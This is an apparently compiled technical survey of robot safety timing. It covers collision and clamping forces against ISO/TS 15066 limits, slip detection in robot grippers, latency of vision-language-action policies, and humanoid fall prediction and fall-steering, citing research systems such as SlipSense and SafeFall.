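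The experiment is only limited evidence that the reflex protects people. The robot struck a stationary box, which doesn't recoil or bruise as a person would, and even the higher peak force was less than a tenth of what ISO/TS 15066 permits for a brief blow to the hand. The experiment also used the longest possible wait for the policy. The average wait would be half that, so the typical benefit over an ordinary policy is probably smaller than the factor of 2.15. Wang and colleagues also staged collisions with moving people and report that the reflex worked, but they don't give the forces. The reflex doesn't cover contacts between the patches, and in trials comparing versions of the system, even the full version touched the same obstacle again 59% of the time.

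The reflex also worked while a person was driving the robot remotely. Wang and colleagues added the withdrawal to the driver's requested movement and passed both through a general-purpose policy. The reaction was markedly slower because this policy smooths out sudden changes, but it did not depend on the driver noticing the contact.

### When a body part is trapped

All these figures are for transient contact, a brief blow after which the struck body part is free to move away. In clamping, the robot traps the body part against something, such as a table, a wall or another part of the robot, and the force persists. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the American union United Auto Workers, according to which most injuries from robots involved clamping.

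Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but still uses a formula that assumes the hand can recoil. For the hand example, that method gives a speed limit of 0.70 m/s. A hand pressed against a table can't recoil, so the calculation has to use the robot's full 5 kg instead of the combined mass of 0.54 kg, which lowers the limit to 0.23 m/s. At 0.70 m/s, the force on the trapped hand would reach about 430 N, three times what is permitted.

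Even a very slow robot is dangerous if it keeps pushing. When a robot compresses a trapped hand at 1 cm/s, the force passes 140 N in about 0.19 seconds, well before the fastest remote response calculated earlier, which took 0.45 seconds.

A light arm can also push very hard in some postures. When an arm is almost straight, a small turn of the elbow moves the tip very little, and the motor's torque produces a very large force along the arm. Haddadin and colleagues calculated what would happen if their 14 kg arm slowly straightened against a head that could not move. Without collision detection, it could break the upper jaw if it made contact anywhere in roughly the last 27 cm before the arm was fully straight. With detection, only the last 2 cm or so remained dangerous, and the team recommended barring the robot from that posture, which few tasks need. The upper jaw breaks at 660 N, after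 the robot has pressed it in by less than 7 mm. At 1 cm/s, that takes about two thirds of a second.

A heavy robot's first squeeze may be fatal. The team simulated blows at 2 m/s to a chest with no room to move, with each robot braking as hard as it could. The 14 kg arm compressed the chest by 1.4 cm, the 235 kg robot by 6.6 cm, and the 2,350 kg robot by more than 22 cm, about the full depth of an adult's chest. Releasing the person quickly would not help, so people have to be kept away from such heavy machines while they move at that speed.

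For lighter robots, how the robot reacts to the collision matters, and the usual reaction can be the wrong one. Vorndamme and colleagues note that a rapid stop is the only collision reaction that safety standards define. It works well if the person can step away, but if they are trapped, a robot that stops and holds its position keeps them there. Pulling back frees them, but the robot may hit someone or something behind it. Going limp lets the person push the arm away, although anything in its gripper may then tip or fall. The team also tested combinations, including stopping for 100 ms and then pulling back, and going limp until the arm has moved 2 cm and then stopping.

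The robot therefore needs to detect whether it has struck someone or trapped them. *SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to a robot with three legs joined to a moving platform, which can trap a hand between two parts of a leg as the leg folds. The software estimates the outside force from the motor currents and joint angles, and neural networks classify the contact. The robot retracts after an ordinary collision and opens the leg that has closed on the person after clamping. In tests at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, it ended all 72 contacts within 25 to 275 ms, before a remote operator could have begun to respond, and the forces stayed below the ISO/TS 15066 limits.

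### Who can free a trapped person

If the robot doesn't let go by itself, the trapped person can get free only if they have the strength and a free hand, and if the arm yields when pushed. An arm with locked brakes won't yield. A colleague nearby can push harder, or use a brake release if there is one and they know where it is. Neither person needs a network connection to do this, which is a good reason to put the release on the robot itself.

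A remote human is an option once the robot has stopped pushing and the remaining force is tolerable. Even the fastest remote response takes almost the full half second that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief contact, so a remote human almost always deals with sustained contact. Someone whose sleeve or hand is stuck under a stationary robot arm, with little pressure on it, can wait the 3 to 20 seconds or more that a remote human may need to take over. Someone whose chest is under enough pressure to stop them breathing has a few minutes at most, and someone whose hand is in a closing joint has no time to wait.

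The remote operator's main difficulty is knowing which way to move the robot. A robot arm that traps someone may also hide them from the camera, and moving it the wrong way presses it harder against them. A vehicle that moves off after a collision can cause far worse injuries, as when a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian it had just struck. Letting a robot arm go limp is usually safer than steering it, because the trapped person can then feel which direction relieves the pressure. If the arm has to move under power, retracing its path is a sensible first choice, since that space was free a moment earlier.

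In the system that Vorndamme and colleagues built, the robot completes its reflex after a serious contact, then waits for a signal before resuming work. The signal can be a touch, a command from a user or the end of a set delay. A remote operator could give the command after speaking to the person and checking that they are clear of the robot. A set delay is the worst of the three options here because it can run out while the person is still trapped.

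## Objects slipping from a robot's grip

A robot can also hurt someone by dropping what it carries. Its fingers hold most objects by friction alone, so the time to harm starts when the object begins to slip.

### How friction gives way

A grip holds as long as

*F*<sub>load</sub> ≤ *μ* × *F*<sub>grip</sub>

Here *F*<sub>load</sub> is the force pulling the object along the surface of the fingers, *F*<sub>grip</sub> is the total force with which the fingers press on it, and *μ* is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the two surfaces. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* gives the limit in this form for an object pinched between thumb and index finger.

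A 1 kg bottle weighs 9.8 N. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the fingers must press with at least 19.6 N in total. If the robot then accelerates the bottle upward at 3 m/s², the load rises to 12.8 N and the required grip force to 25.6 N, so a grip that was adequate while the arm stood still can fail once it moves. Condensation that halves the friction doubles the force needed. Squeezing much harder than necessary would avoid most slips, but it would crush paper cups and eggs.

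Sliding rarely starts across the whole contact at once. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics*, give the standard model for a round contact of radius *a*. As the load grows, the rim begins to slide while a central region of radius *c* still sticks:

*c*/*a* = (1 − *F*<sub>load</sub> / *μF*<sub>grip</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>

At half the friction limit, 63% of the contact area still sticks. At 90% of the limit, 22% sticks, and at the limit none does. Engineers call the early stage, when only part of the contact slides, incipient slip, and the sliding of the whole contact gross slip. A sensor that detects sliding at the rim can therefore give a warning before the object has visibly moved. The percentages come from a model that assumes a perfectly round contact with even friction, so they are only a guide for real objects.

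Once the whole contact slides, the object accelerates under the part of its weight that friction no longer supports. An object released completely falls 20 mm, about the length of a fingertip, in 0.064 seconds, and 0.44 m in 0.3 seconds. If friction still supports 90% of the weight, the first 20 mm takes 0.2 seconds. Some slides hardly accelerate, such as when someone slowly pulls a cable out of the robot's hand. At a steady 18 mm/s, the cable takes 1.1 seconds to slide 20 mm.

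| Time before the grip tightens | Object released completely | Friction still carries 90% of the weight | Steady slide at 18 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 4 mm | 0.4 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 74 ms | 27 mm | 3 mm | 1 mm |
| 0.2 s | 20 cm | 2 cm | 4 mm |
| 0.45 s, fastest remote response | 1 m | 10 cm | 8 mm |

A box dropped from waist height hits the floor at about the time the fastest remote operator's command takes effect. If the box slips slowly, that operator has enough time in principle, but would have to notice a few millimetres of movement on video, possibly with the robot's fingers blocking the view. An ordinary stop command would not help, because stopping the arm does not tighten the grip.

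### The human grip reflex

People constantly correct slips without thinking. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of what robots could borrow from the nervous system, reports that grip force rises 74 ± 9 ms after a tiny slip. The person is not yet aware of the slip at that point. A deliberate response takes 150 ms or more.

Sensing takes up very little of the 74 ms. *Human low-threshold mechanoafferent responses to pure changes in friction* cites recordings in which touch nerves in the hand fired about 10 ms after a slip began. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* says processing in the brain and spinal cord takes about 15 ms, though it gives a slower 100 to 150 ms for the whole response to an outside disturbance. The rest of the 74 ms is presumably the time it takes for signals to travel along the nerves and for the muscles to contract.

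Even this reflex is too slow for an object that is already falling. *Grip Stabilization through Independent Finger Tactile Feedback Control* puts the start of the human response at 60 to 80 ms and the build-up of substantial force at 50 to 100 ms or more, which is too long to save a stable grasp once obvious slipping has begun. In the table, a released object would have left the fingertips after 74 ms. People keep hold of objects because they react to partial slip. In the experiments in *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, people tightened their grip when a surface suddenly became more slippery, even though the object had not moved in their hand. A robot that matched the human reaction time but did not detect partial slip or keep some grip in reserve would drop more objects than a person does.

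### From a vibration to a tighter grip

A robot's slip reflex has four steps, and each takes time.

The first is sensing. A sliding surface sticks and releases many times a second, which makes the fingertip vibrate, and the pressure pattern on the finger shifts as the object moves. An accelerometer or a film that produces a voltage when strained can detect the vibration, while a grid of pressure sensors shows where the object is pressing. Some fingertips contain a small camera that films a soft gel from behind. These can show partial slip directly, but Zhang and Deng give their usual rate as 30 to 60 pictures a second, so a new picture arrives every 17 to 33 ms.

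Next, software has to decide whether the signals come from a slip. Motors and knocks also cause vibration, and the pressure pattern changes whenever the robot adjusts its grip. Collecting more data before deciding reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

The robot must then choose how hard each finger should press. Two opposed fingers can both squeeze harder by the same amount. With three fingers spaced unevenly around a jar, equal increases would push the jar sideways or turn it, so the software has to find increases that cancel each other out.

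Finally, the motors have to build up the force and the object has to come to rest, which can take far longer than the other steps. In bench trials reported in *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (Ayral, Aloui and Grossard, 2026), the object took another 185 ms on average to stop after the grip began to tighten, partly because the team raised the force gradually. It moved only 2.8 mm in that time, because even a modest increase in grip slows a slide early on.

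*FORTE* (Shang, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft gripper that measures air pressure in channels inside its fingers and detects slips within 100 ms, with 93% accuracy. The controller in *TactileReflex* (2026) runs about 12 times a second, so up to 83 ms can pass between steps. A released object falls 34 mm in that time.

### SlipSense

*SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-documented fast slip detectors, from the chipmaker Analog Devices. Its fingertip contains a pressure grid with 942 working points, read 240 times a second, and an accelerometer, read 8,000 times a second. A neural network uses the last quarter of a second of both signals to classify each new reading as no contact, a stable grip or a slip.

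To train and test the network, the team needed to know exactly when each slip began, so they clamped one end of an object in a motorised stand, held the other end in the gripper, and had the stand pull at 2 to 18 mm/s. They counted a slip as started once the object had moved 0.07 mm. The network detected 76% of slips within 23.1 ms, including 2.3 ms of computing.

Both sensors proved necessary. Simple rules applied to one signal reacted within one or two readings but wrongly reported a slip about a fifth of the time. A network that received only pressure data made fewer mistakes but took 85 to 150 ms to react. With both signals, the network wrongly reported a slip in 1.6% of readings from objects it had not been trained on, or almost four times a second at 240 readings a second. Many of these errors probably fall around the beginning and end of real slips, where an extra squeeze does little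 harm, but the error rate alone is not enough to determine how often a robot would squeeze something fragile unnecessarily.

Detection took longer than 23.1 ms for 24% of slips, but most of these were very slow, so the object moved little before the slip was detected. At 2 mm/s, the longest delay was about 440 ms, in which the object moved less than a millimetre. At 18 mm/s, the longest delay was 83 ms, in which it slid 1.5 mm. Across all five speeds, the object slid at most roughly 2 mm before detection.

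The team then connected the detector to a robot hand that closes its fingers further when it detects a slip. In 100 trials, four people pulled ten unfamiliar objects, including several types of cable, at various angles. The system detected every slip, raised no false alarms and kept hold of the object 95 times. In the other five, the hand had gripped a cable near the edge of a sensor, and closing the fingers further pushed it out.

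Grip force peaked about 50 ms after detection. Adding the 23 ms gives roughly 73 ms, about when a human grip only begins to tighten. An object released completely falls 26 mm in that time and is lost. If friction still supports half the weight, the object falls 13 mm, and the fingers may still catch it.

The tests leave out the slips most likely to end in a drop. A released object passes 18 mm/s, the highest speed on the test stand, after 2 ms. Faster slips were generally easier to detect, so this may not be a serious problem, but nobody measured detection above that speed. Shang and colleagues also object to tests in which people pull objects out of a robot's hand. Those slips start from a firm grip, so the sensor signals may differ from those of natural slips, which happen because the grip is too weak. Jian and colleagues also had no timing data for slips while the robot's arm is moving,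 which is when the load rises. They ran the network on a workstation graphics processor instead of a computer that fits inside a robot.

### A 20 ms detector in a 400 ms loop

Ayral and colleagues used a gripper with four fingers, each with three segments. Under each segment are a vibration-sensitive film and an 8 × 8 pressure grid. The films detect slipping. The software uses the pressure grids and joint angles to locate where each finger touches the object, then calculates which forces at those points would cancel out. It doesn't need a model of the object or an estimate of the friction. It increases the grip forces in the calculated proportions until the slipping stops.

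The detector registered a slip after 20.4 ms on average, based on recorded signals from 20 bench trials. Updating the contact points took less than 5 ms and choosing the forces took about 4 ms, so the team calculated that a complete system could command a tighter grip after about 30 ms.

The system they actually ran was much slower. Its slip detector sat outside the gripper's controller and received the touch data in blocks. Recording a block took 350 ms, sending it 100 ms and analysing it 30 ms. The team puts the delay at 100 to 400 ms, presumably depending on where in a block the slip began. The longest delay is close to the fastest remote human's time of 450 ms.

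The gripper still stopped the slips the team describes, but only after the object had moved 3 to 20 mm. The shortest delay did not produce the shortest slip. In one trial, the pull rose from 2 to 6 N, the grip tightened after 220 ms, and the object moved 3 mm. In another, with a pull of 10 N, the grip tightened after 130 ms, but the object moved 19 mm. A motorised slide held the object in all these trials. A freely falling object would have dropped about 8 cm in 130 ms and almost 80 cm in 400 ms.

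Because the data arrived in blocks, the controller also had to apply one large squeeze per slip instead of several small ones. Even with faster data, small squeezes would need a better signal for when to stop. The detector took 127 ms on average to register that a slip had ended, and a hand that kept tightening during that time could break an egg that was no longer slipping.

Running a reflex on the robot avoids the delay from the human and the long-distance network, but slow data handling can add nearly as much back. A designer therefore needs to measure, on the finished robot, the time from the start of a slip to a restored grip.

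### Slow policies and fast touch

Policies for handling objects are often much larger and slower than the humanoid balance policies described earlier. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and output movements.

Zhang and Deng put one calculation by such a model at 50 to 300 ms. The motors need a new target at least every 20 ms, so the model outputs a batch of movements covering the next half second to two seconds, and the robot carries out one batch while the model prepares the next. New sensor readings cannot change a batch that is already under way. If the batch sets the fingers 60 mm apart, they stay there even as the bottle slides out.

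Suppose a policy reads its sensors every half second and then needs 0.3 seconds to calculate a response. If an object starts to slip just after a reading, the policy may not respond for 0.8 seconds. A bottle dropped from one metre would hit the floor about a third of a second before that response.

Giving the model a sense of touch does not make it fast enough to save a falling object. In *SimpleTouch*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added touch to an existing VLA, which helped it plan contact better and raised its success on four real tasks, including picking up crisps and inserting a USB plug, from 37.5% to 71.3%. But the model reads touch only once per batch, and one calculation took 0.623 seconds on average in simulated tasks.

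Several teams have instead paired the slow model with a small, fast program that uses touch to correct each batch of movements as the robot carries it out. In *T-WLA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the large model stores a summary of the scene with each batch. A small network combines that summary with the latest touch readings and adjusts the movements that the robot has not yet started. Across four delicate tasks, the robot succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 44.25% when the team switched touch off. The success rate for moving an egg, which tends to slip slightly in the hand, rose only from 17% to 22%.

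It is unclear how much of this gain came from speed. The small network could make 119 corrections a second on a data-centre processor, but only about 10 when the team connected a real hand to a laptop. Even in a selected ten-second stretch, each fingertip delivered a reading only every 120 ms, during which a released object falls 7 cm. In a separate test on recorded human hand movements, the team froze the touch readings at the start of each batch, and the corrections helped almost exactly as much as before. Touch readings were evidently useful in that test even when they were not fresh, perhaps because the recordings contain few sudden slips.

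*AT-VLA* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from speed. Its robot uses touch only while it is in contact with something, and then updates its movements three times for each update of the vision and language part. Each fast update takes 0.04 seconds to compute. The robot completed 23 of 60 attempts at tasks such as unzipping a bag and wiping a vase when touch and vision ran at the same rate, and 30 when touch updated faster. The gripper still sometimes slipped while unscrewing a lid, because it had not gripped firmly enough at the start.

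Both teams report how often the robot finished its task, which is a reasonable way to compare policies. But that figure doesn't show how long the robot took to restore a slipping grip or how many drops the fast program prevented. SlipSense measures timing carefully, but without a VLA controlling the hand. A convincing test would measure timing as carefully with a VLA in control, and would stage slips at random moments within a batch.

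The fast layer also has to work with the slow one. Ayral and colleagues' controller adds extra force to whatever the main controller requests, and chooses that force so that it does not move the object. Otherwise, the next batch of commands could loosen the grip again, much as the humanoid's policy worked against its collision reflex. *TactileReflex* runs under the control of either a learned policy or a human operator with a virtual-reality headset, but leaves direct integration with VLAs to future work. When a human is in control, the person decides where the hand goes, as in guarded motion, while the local loop maintains the grip regardless of video delay.

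### A dropped box, a knife and a cup of coffee

How dangerous a slip is depends on the object and on who is underneath. A robot that drops a box of towels in an empty aisle loses only a little time. A 5 kg box that falls one metre lands at 4.4 m/s, which is enough to injure a foot.

A knife leaves less time, because it can cut someone before it reaches the floor. A falling knife reaches a worker's hand 10 cm below it in 0.14 seconds. It can also rotate in the grip without falling and end up pointing at someone. SlipSense detected rotating slips in its trials with people, but the team did not measure how quickly it did so.

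Hot coffee can scald someone if the cup merely tilts in the robot's hand, and a strong grip reflex may make matters worse by crushing a paper cup. For loads like these, the dependable precautions are those in place before a slip, such as a sheath on the knife, a lid on the cup, a tray or closed container, and a route that avoids carrying the load over people. Slower movements also help because they reduce the force on the grip.

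A remote human can help after a dropped object has stopped moving, or before it falls if the robot can put it down. If a load keeps slipping slowly after the robot has tightened its grip as far as it safely can, the robot should lower it onto the nearest clear surface by itself and then ask for help. After an ordinary drop, the operator can check the object for damage through the cameras and have the robot pick it up again. If a knife falls, the operator should keep the robot still and warn people nearby before anyone tries to retrieve it. After a coffee spill, the operator should first call someone on site, because a burn needs cooling at once, and then keep people and robots off the wet floor.

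## Falls of legged robots

A falling humanoid is much heavier than most of the boxes it carries. A robot arm bolted to the floor or a cart on four wheels stays upright with its motors off, but a humanoid has to correct its balance constantly and topples when a correction fails or comes too late. Prather's slides for the standards organisation ASTM International, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, rank stability first among the safety concerns about humanoids and note that no current standard fully addresses it. ISO has begun work on a standard for robots that must balance actively, ISO 25785-1.

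### A standing robot as an inverted pendulum

The simplest useful model replaces the robot with an inverted pendulum: a single mass at the height of the robot's centre of mass, on a stiff, weightless rod that pivots at the edge of the foot. If the rod has length *h* and leans at an angle *θ* from vertical, gravity makes the lean accelerate:

angular acceleration = (*g*/*h*) sin *θ*

For small angles sin *θ* is close to *θ*, and a robot that starts from rest at a lean of *θ*<sub>0</sub> follows

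*θ*(*t*) = *θ*<sub>0</sub> cosh(*t*/*τ*), with *τ* = √(*h*/*g*)

The function cosh starts at 1 and grows slowly at first, but soon increases by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval *τ*. For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, *τ* is 0.30 seconds, so once the fall is under way the lean doubles every 0.21 seconds.

If the robot starts from rest at 5°, it reaches 45° when cosh(*t*/*τ*) equals 9, which takes 2.89*τ*, or about 0.9 seconds. It hits the floor roughly 0.2 seconds later. If a push also gives the centre of mass a speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot reaches 45° after 0.55 seconds.

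These times fit other estimates. *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots*, by Goswami, Yun and colleagues, cites a fall time of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds for a full-sized humanoid knocked over from upright by a mild push. People fall about as fast. In biomechanical data from the same paper, an adult who starts from rest, leaning 5° backwards, falls in 0.75 seconds with bent knees and 0.87 seconds with straight knees.

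Using the exact equation instead of the small-angle approximation changes the time to 45° by only about 5 ms. The starting lean matters far more. The same robot takes 1.4 seconds if it starts at 1° instead of 5°. Spreading the mass evenly along the rod, which is closer to a real body, slows the fall by about 15%. A shorter robot falls faster, because *τ* shrinks with height. The model also leaves out everything a robot does to save itself, such as bending its knees, swinging its arms or taking a step.

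### Stepping and the point of no return

A robot can recover from a gentle push without stepping, by pressing down with its toes. After a harder push, it has to step to the capture point, the spot on the ground where it could place a foot and come to rest above that foot. If the robot's centre of mass stays at a constant height, the capture point lies ahead of it by a distance equal to the centre of mass's speed × *τ*.

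If a robot's toes reach 10 cm in front of its centre of mass, a forward push that gives it a speed of 0.5 m/s puts the capture point 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass. That is 5 cm beyond the toes, so pressing down with them is no longer enough to keep its balance. If the robot does nothing, the 5 cm gap grows exponentially, to 14 cm after 0.3 seconds, 37 cm after 0.6 seconds and 1 metre after 0.9 seconds.

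Suppose the robot can place a foot at most 50 cm beyond where its toes were and needs 0.3 seconds to swing the leg. The capture point passes 50 cm after 0.69 seconds, so the step has to begin within 0.39 seconds of the push. After that, no step can prevent the fall. At the deadline, the robot is leaning by only about 10° and might look recoverable on a video screen. Even the fastest remote response calculated earlier, 0.45 seconds, would be too late.

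Goswami and colleagues use the term "fall trigger boundary" for the limit of the states from which a particular balance controller can recover. A better controller or a longer stride moves this boundary outwards. Once the robot crosses it, the software should switch from keeping the robot balanced to controlling how it falls.

A robot can also avoid some falls by bracing itself against a nearby wall. In *First do not fall*, Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to choose, within milliseconds, where a damaged humanoid should put its hand on a wall. In simulation, a robot 1.75 m tall and weighing 100 kg avoided more than 75% of the falls that a wall could have prevented. The method also worked on the real robot, but it requires a wall within reach.

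### How software predicts a fall

A fall predictor runs alongside the robot's policy and classifies each moment as safe or falling. Early versions compared the robot's tilt with a fixed limit. Newer ones are neural networks trained on thousands of falls, most of them simulated.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a predictor for the Unitree G1, and a policy that takes over once a fall seems unavoidable and lands the robot as gently as it can. The predictor receives the pelvis's tilt, the robot's rate of turn, and the angle and speed of every joint. It needs no cameras or force sensors. It runs 50 times a second, and each calculation takes less than half a millisecond.

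To collect examples, the team made a simulated G1 fall while it walked. They had identified six causes of falls on the real robot, and reproduced each one:

- noise in the sensor readings, 2 to 10 times stronger than the walking policy had met in training
- shoves that changed the torso's speed by up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways
- slips of the supporting foot
- trips over obstacles up to 15 cm high
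- delays of up to 200 ms between sensing and movement
- errors in the robot's assumed physical properties, such as joint stiffness or the position of its centre of mass.

Real falls often have several causes, so each of the 81,920 simulated runs combined one to three of them.

Labelling the data was harder, because a robot passes gradually from a wobble it can correct to a fall it can't, and nobody can mark the exact moment. The team labelled the first two thirds of the time before impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. They left the stretch in between out of the training so that the network wouldn't learn from doubtful labels. When the "falling" label started 200 ms before impact, this omission cut the false alarm rate from 0.35% to 0.06% and increased the lead time from 180 to 410 ms.

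The choice of network mattered less. A simpler network that used only the last five readings gave 440 ms of warning and 0.09% false alarms.

### What an earlier warning costs

Starting the "falling" label earlier gives more warning, but the predictor then misclassifies more wobbles as falls. The last column shows each false alarm rate as wrong readings per minute, at 50 readings a second.

| "Falling" label starts | Lead time | False alarm rate | Wrong readings per minute |
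|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms before impact | 0.29 s | 0.04% | 1.2 |
| 200 ms before impact | 0.41 s | 0.06% | 1.8 |
| 400 ms before impact | 0.70 s | 0.16% | 4.8 |
| Right after the first two thirds, with nothing left out | 1.22 s | 4.1% | 123 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the 410 ms to the 100 ms label in their text but to the 200 ms label in their table of results. The table is probably right, since the 0.06% false alarm rate in their conclusion also belongs to the 200 ms version.

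The team recommends going from 0.41 to 0.70 seconds where protecting the hardware matters most. But a false alarm makes the landing policy take over and put a robot on the floor that would have stayed up. Almost two wrong readings a minute would make the robot useless if they came at random during normal walking, but the simulated runs were full of shoves and slips, and the errors probably cluster around the worst moments. On the real G1, the predictor raised no false alarms when the team pushed the robot gently enough for it to recover. Nobody has published the number of needless falls per thousand hours of ordinary work, which is the figure a warehouse would need.

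The predictor also depends on how the robot walks. When the team tried a walking policy with a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor but not the landing policy. A software update that alters the gait could therefore weaken the fall warning without anyone noticing.

### How SafeFall lands the robot

In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 4,036 N when the robot kept trying to walk and 1,279 N with SafeFall, a reduction of 68.3%. That comparison favors SafeFall, since a robot that keeps trying to walk does nothing to protect itself. Compared with a more realistic alternative, in which the motors only resist movement, SafeFall reduced the force by 59%. The share of falls in which the head or hands struck something dropped from 56% to 0.7%.

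The robot typically pulls up its legs so that its lower body lands first, then braces with its elbows and turns its hands out of the way. It sometimes twists its waist by 180°, which no person could do.

The team also tested SafeFall on a real G1 by shoving it while it walked, letting it step off a 30 cm platform and tripping it while it ran at 3 m/s. SafeFall lowered the peak impulse over 100 ms by 22.1% compared with motors that only resist movement. This figure isn't comparable with the 68.3%, because impulse adds up force over time, and a longer, softer landing can cut the peak force sharply while changing the impulse much less. In simulation, impulse fell by 18%, though the team defined it slightly differently there.

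Other teams have also found that an active landing is better than a passive one. Of the methods compared in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), letting a G1 fall with no motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) trained a humanoid to fall softly, but the researchers started each fall by placing the robot in an unstable position. They note that a robot in real use would need a fall predictor to trigger the landing.

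SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although falls on stairs and from ledges often cause the worst damage. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) addresses this limitation with a single policy that uses a depth camera's view of the terrain to soften the fall, handle the impact and stand up again. The researchers transferred the policy from simulation to a real humanoid without further training. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) adds soft protectors to the body and trains the robot to land on them. The tests included a loss of power on a steep slope and a fall from a second floor.

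### Standing Tall

A much longer warning is possible if the robot is standing still. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) describes a fall predictor for Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that is about 1.6 m tall and weighs 48 kg. The predictor uses the last ten readings, a quarter of a second of data, to decide whether to warn of a fall and to estimate how long the robot has until it hits the ground. In 200 simulated tests with sudden shoves and slowly building pushes, it gave an average lead time of 1.17 seconds and no false alarms. The warning came 0.42 seconds after the push began.

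The 1.17 seconds isn't directly comparable with SafeFall's 0.41. Digit stood still, while the simulated G1 walked through trips and slips. SafeFall is also meant to react only when a fall is unavoidable, whereas the Digit predictor reacts while there may still be time to prevent one. It then switches to Agility's own balance controller, which can take a step. In simulation, that controller prevented 97% of falls. A false alarm does less harm than with SafeFall, because the robot only changes controller and stays on its feet.

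The hardware evidence is limited. In 13 online runs, the team pushed Digit with a pole while a slack cable secured it, and the predictor warned of a fall seven times. The recovery controller activated before the robot could fall, so the average lead time of 1.04 seconds is the predictor's own forecast, and nobody knows how many of the seven warnings were false.

The predictor had been trained only on pushes from behind. When simulated pushes came from the side, its false alarm rate rose to 13%. Further training on 400 sideways pushes almost eliminated false alarms, but the predictor then gave about 0.17 seconds less warning on average. SafeFall's table shows the same trade-off between false alarms and warning time on a different robot.

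Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes counting different kinds of warning sign instead of looking only at balance. The estimated probability of an accident is

*P* = (1 − e<sup>−*cq*</sup>) / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*m* − *b*)</sup>)

where *m* is the number of distinct kinds of sign, *q* is how often signs have occurred recently, and *a*, *b* and *c* are tuning constants. The estimate reaches about 0.8 when three kinds coincide. In a typical fall, these would be a small foot slip, a sudden rotation of the torso and a sideways shift of the centre of mass. In the videos Wen examined, all three appeared within about 1.2 seconds, so a robot that waited for the third might have little time left to act on it. Wen has tested the idea on a fall only in simulation.

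### When a person is in the way

Wen collected 126 documented events between people and humanoids from research papers, company reports and online videos. The most common type was a humanoid falling onto a person, with 18 events (14.3%). The collection depends on what people chose to film and publish, so this percentage is not an injury rate, but it does suggest that such falls are a normal way for humanoids to fail.

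A robot of Digit's weight with its centre of mass at 0.9 m can release about 420 J in a fall, more than eight times as much as a 5 kg box dropped from one metre. In the pendulum model, the top of a stiff 1.6 m robot that starts from rest at 5° reaches someone standing 1 m in front of its feet after about 0.8 seconds. It hits them at chest height at about 3.5 m/s, with roughly 90 J of kinetic energy. By comparison, the 14 kg arm in the German crash tests never exceeded 2 m/s. Zanella and colleagues' method for converting a permitted contact speed into a permitted kinetic energy gives about 5 J for the earlier example of a 5 kg robot striking a hand. Comparing a chest impact with a limit for the hand is loose, but the gap is very wide.

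A person struck by a robot may be hurt more by what follows than by the blow itself. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an analysis that predicted severe head injuries when the person then hits the ground. The robot may also land on top of them. A 48 kg robot lying on someone presses down with up to 470 N, more than three times the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 permits in sustained contact with a hand. Cutting the motors doesn't remove that force, because it comes from the robot's weight.

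If a robot falls on a person, SafeFall could make the injury milder or worse. Its training penalised contact forces on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as forces on the torso, thighs and elbows. The reward did not account for people, and the policy has no sensor that could detect one, so a robot that braces with its elbows will do so even if a person is underneath. Pulling up the legs may slow the upper body, which would help a bystander, but nobody has tested this. With SafeFall, the peak force against the floor still averaged 1,279 N, almost twice the 660 N that breaks an upper jaw, though the force on a person would be different because a body is softer than a floor.

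*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people can sacrifice an arm to save their head, because flesh absorbs the blow and heals. A robot's rigid metal parts don't absorb the blow or heal, so the best fall for the robot may differ from a human one. The best fall for a bystander is different again, and is usually one that lands away from them.

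### Steering the fall away from a bystander

In *Safe Fall*, Yun, Goswami and Sakagami (2009) proposed changing the direction of a robot's fall by stepping and by moving the rest of the body. Goswami and colleagues later developed the method in detail. If a person or object is within 1.5 times the robot's height, avoiding them takes priority over limiting damage to the robot. Otherwise, the robot should fall in whatever way damages it least.

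A toppling robot rotates about an edge or corner of its support area, the patch of ground its feet enclose. The method changes that edge, and so the direction of the fall, by lifting one foot or putting it down elsewhere. The software estimates how much time is left, works out where the foot could land by then, and simulates each option with a pendulum model. If stepping is not enough, the robot swings its arms and upper body to turn itself further.

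In one simulation, a humanoid 1.3 m tall and weighing 54 kg was pushed for 0.1 seconds towards an object 1.2 m in front of it. The fall controller started 0.05 seconds after the push ended. Without the controller, the robot's head would have hit the object. Taking a step changed the direction of the fall by about 100°, and adding an upper body movement changed it by 180°, so the robot fell backwards.

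The hardware tests used a NAO robot, 57 cm tall and weighing 5.2 kg, with dolls in three of the four sectors in front of it. Each time the team rearranged the dolls, the robot fell into the empty sector. In a separate test, the software predicted that the robot would fall at 114° to its original direction after lifting its right leg, but it fell at about 90°. Its motors sometimes stalled under the load.

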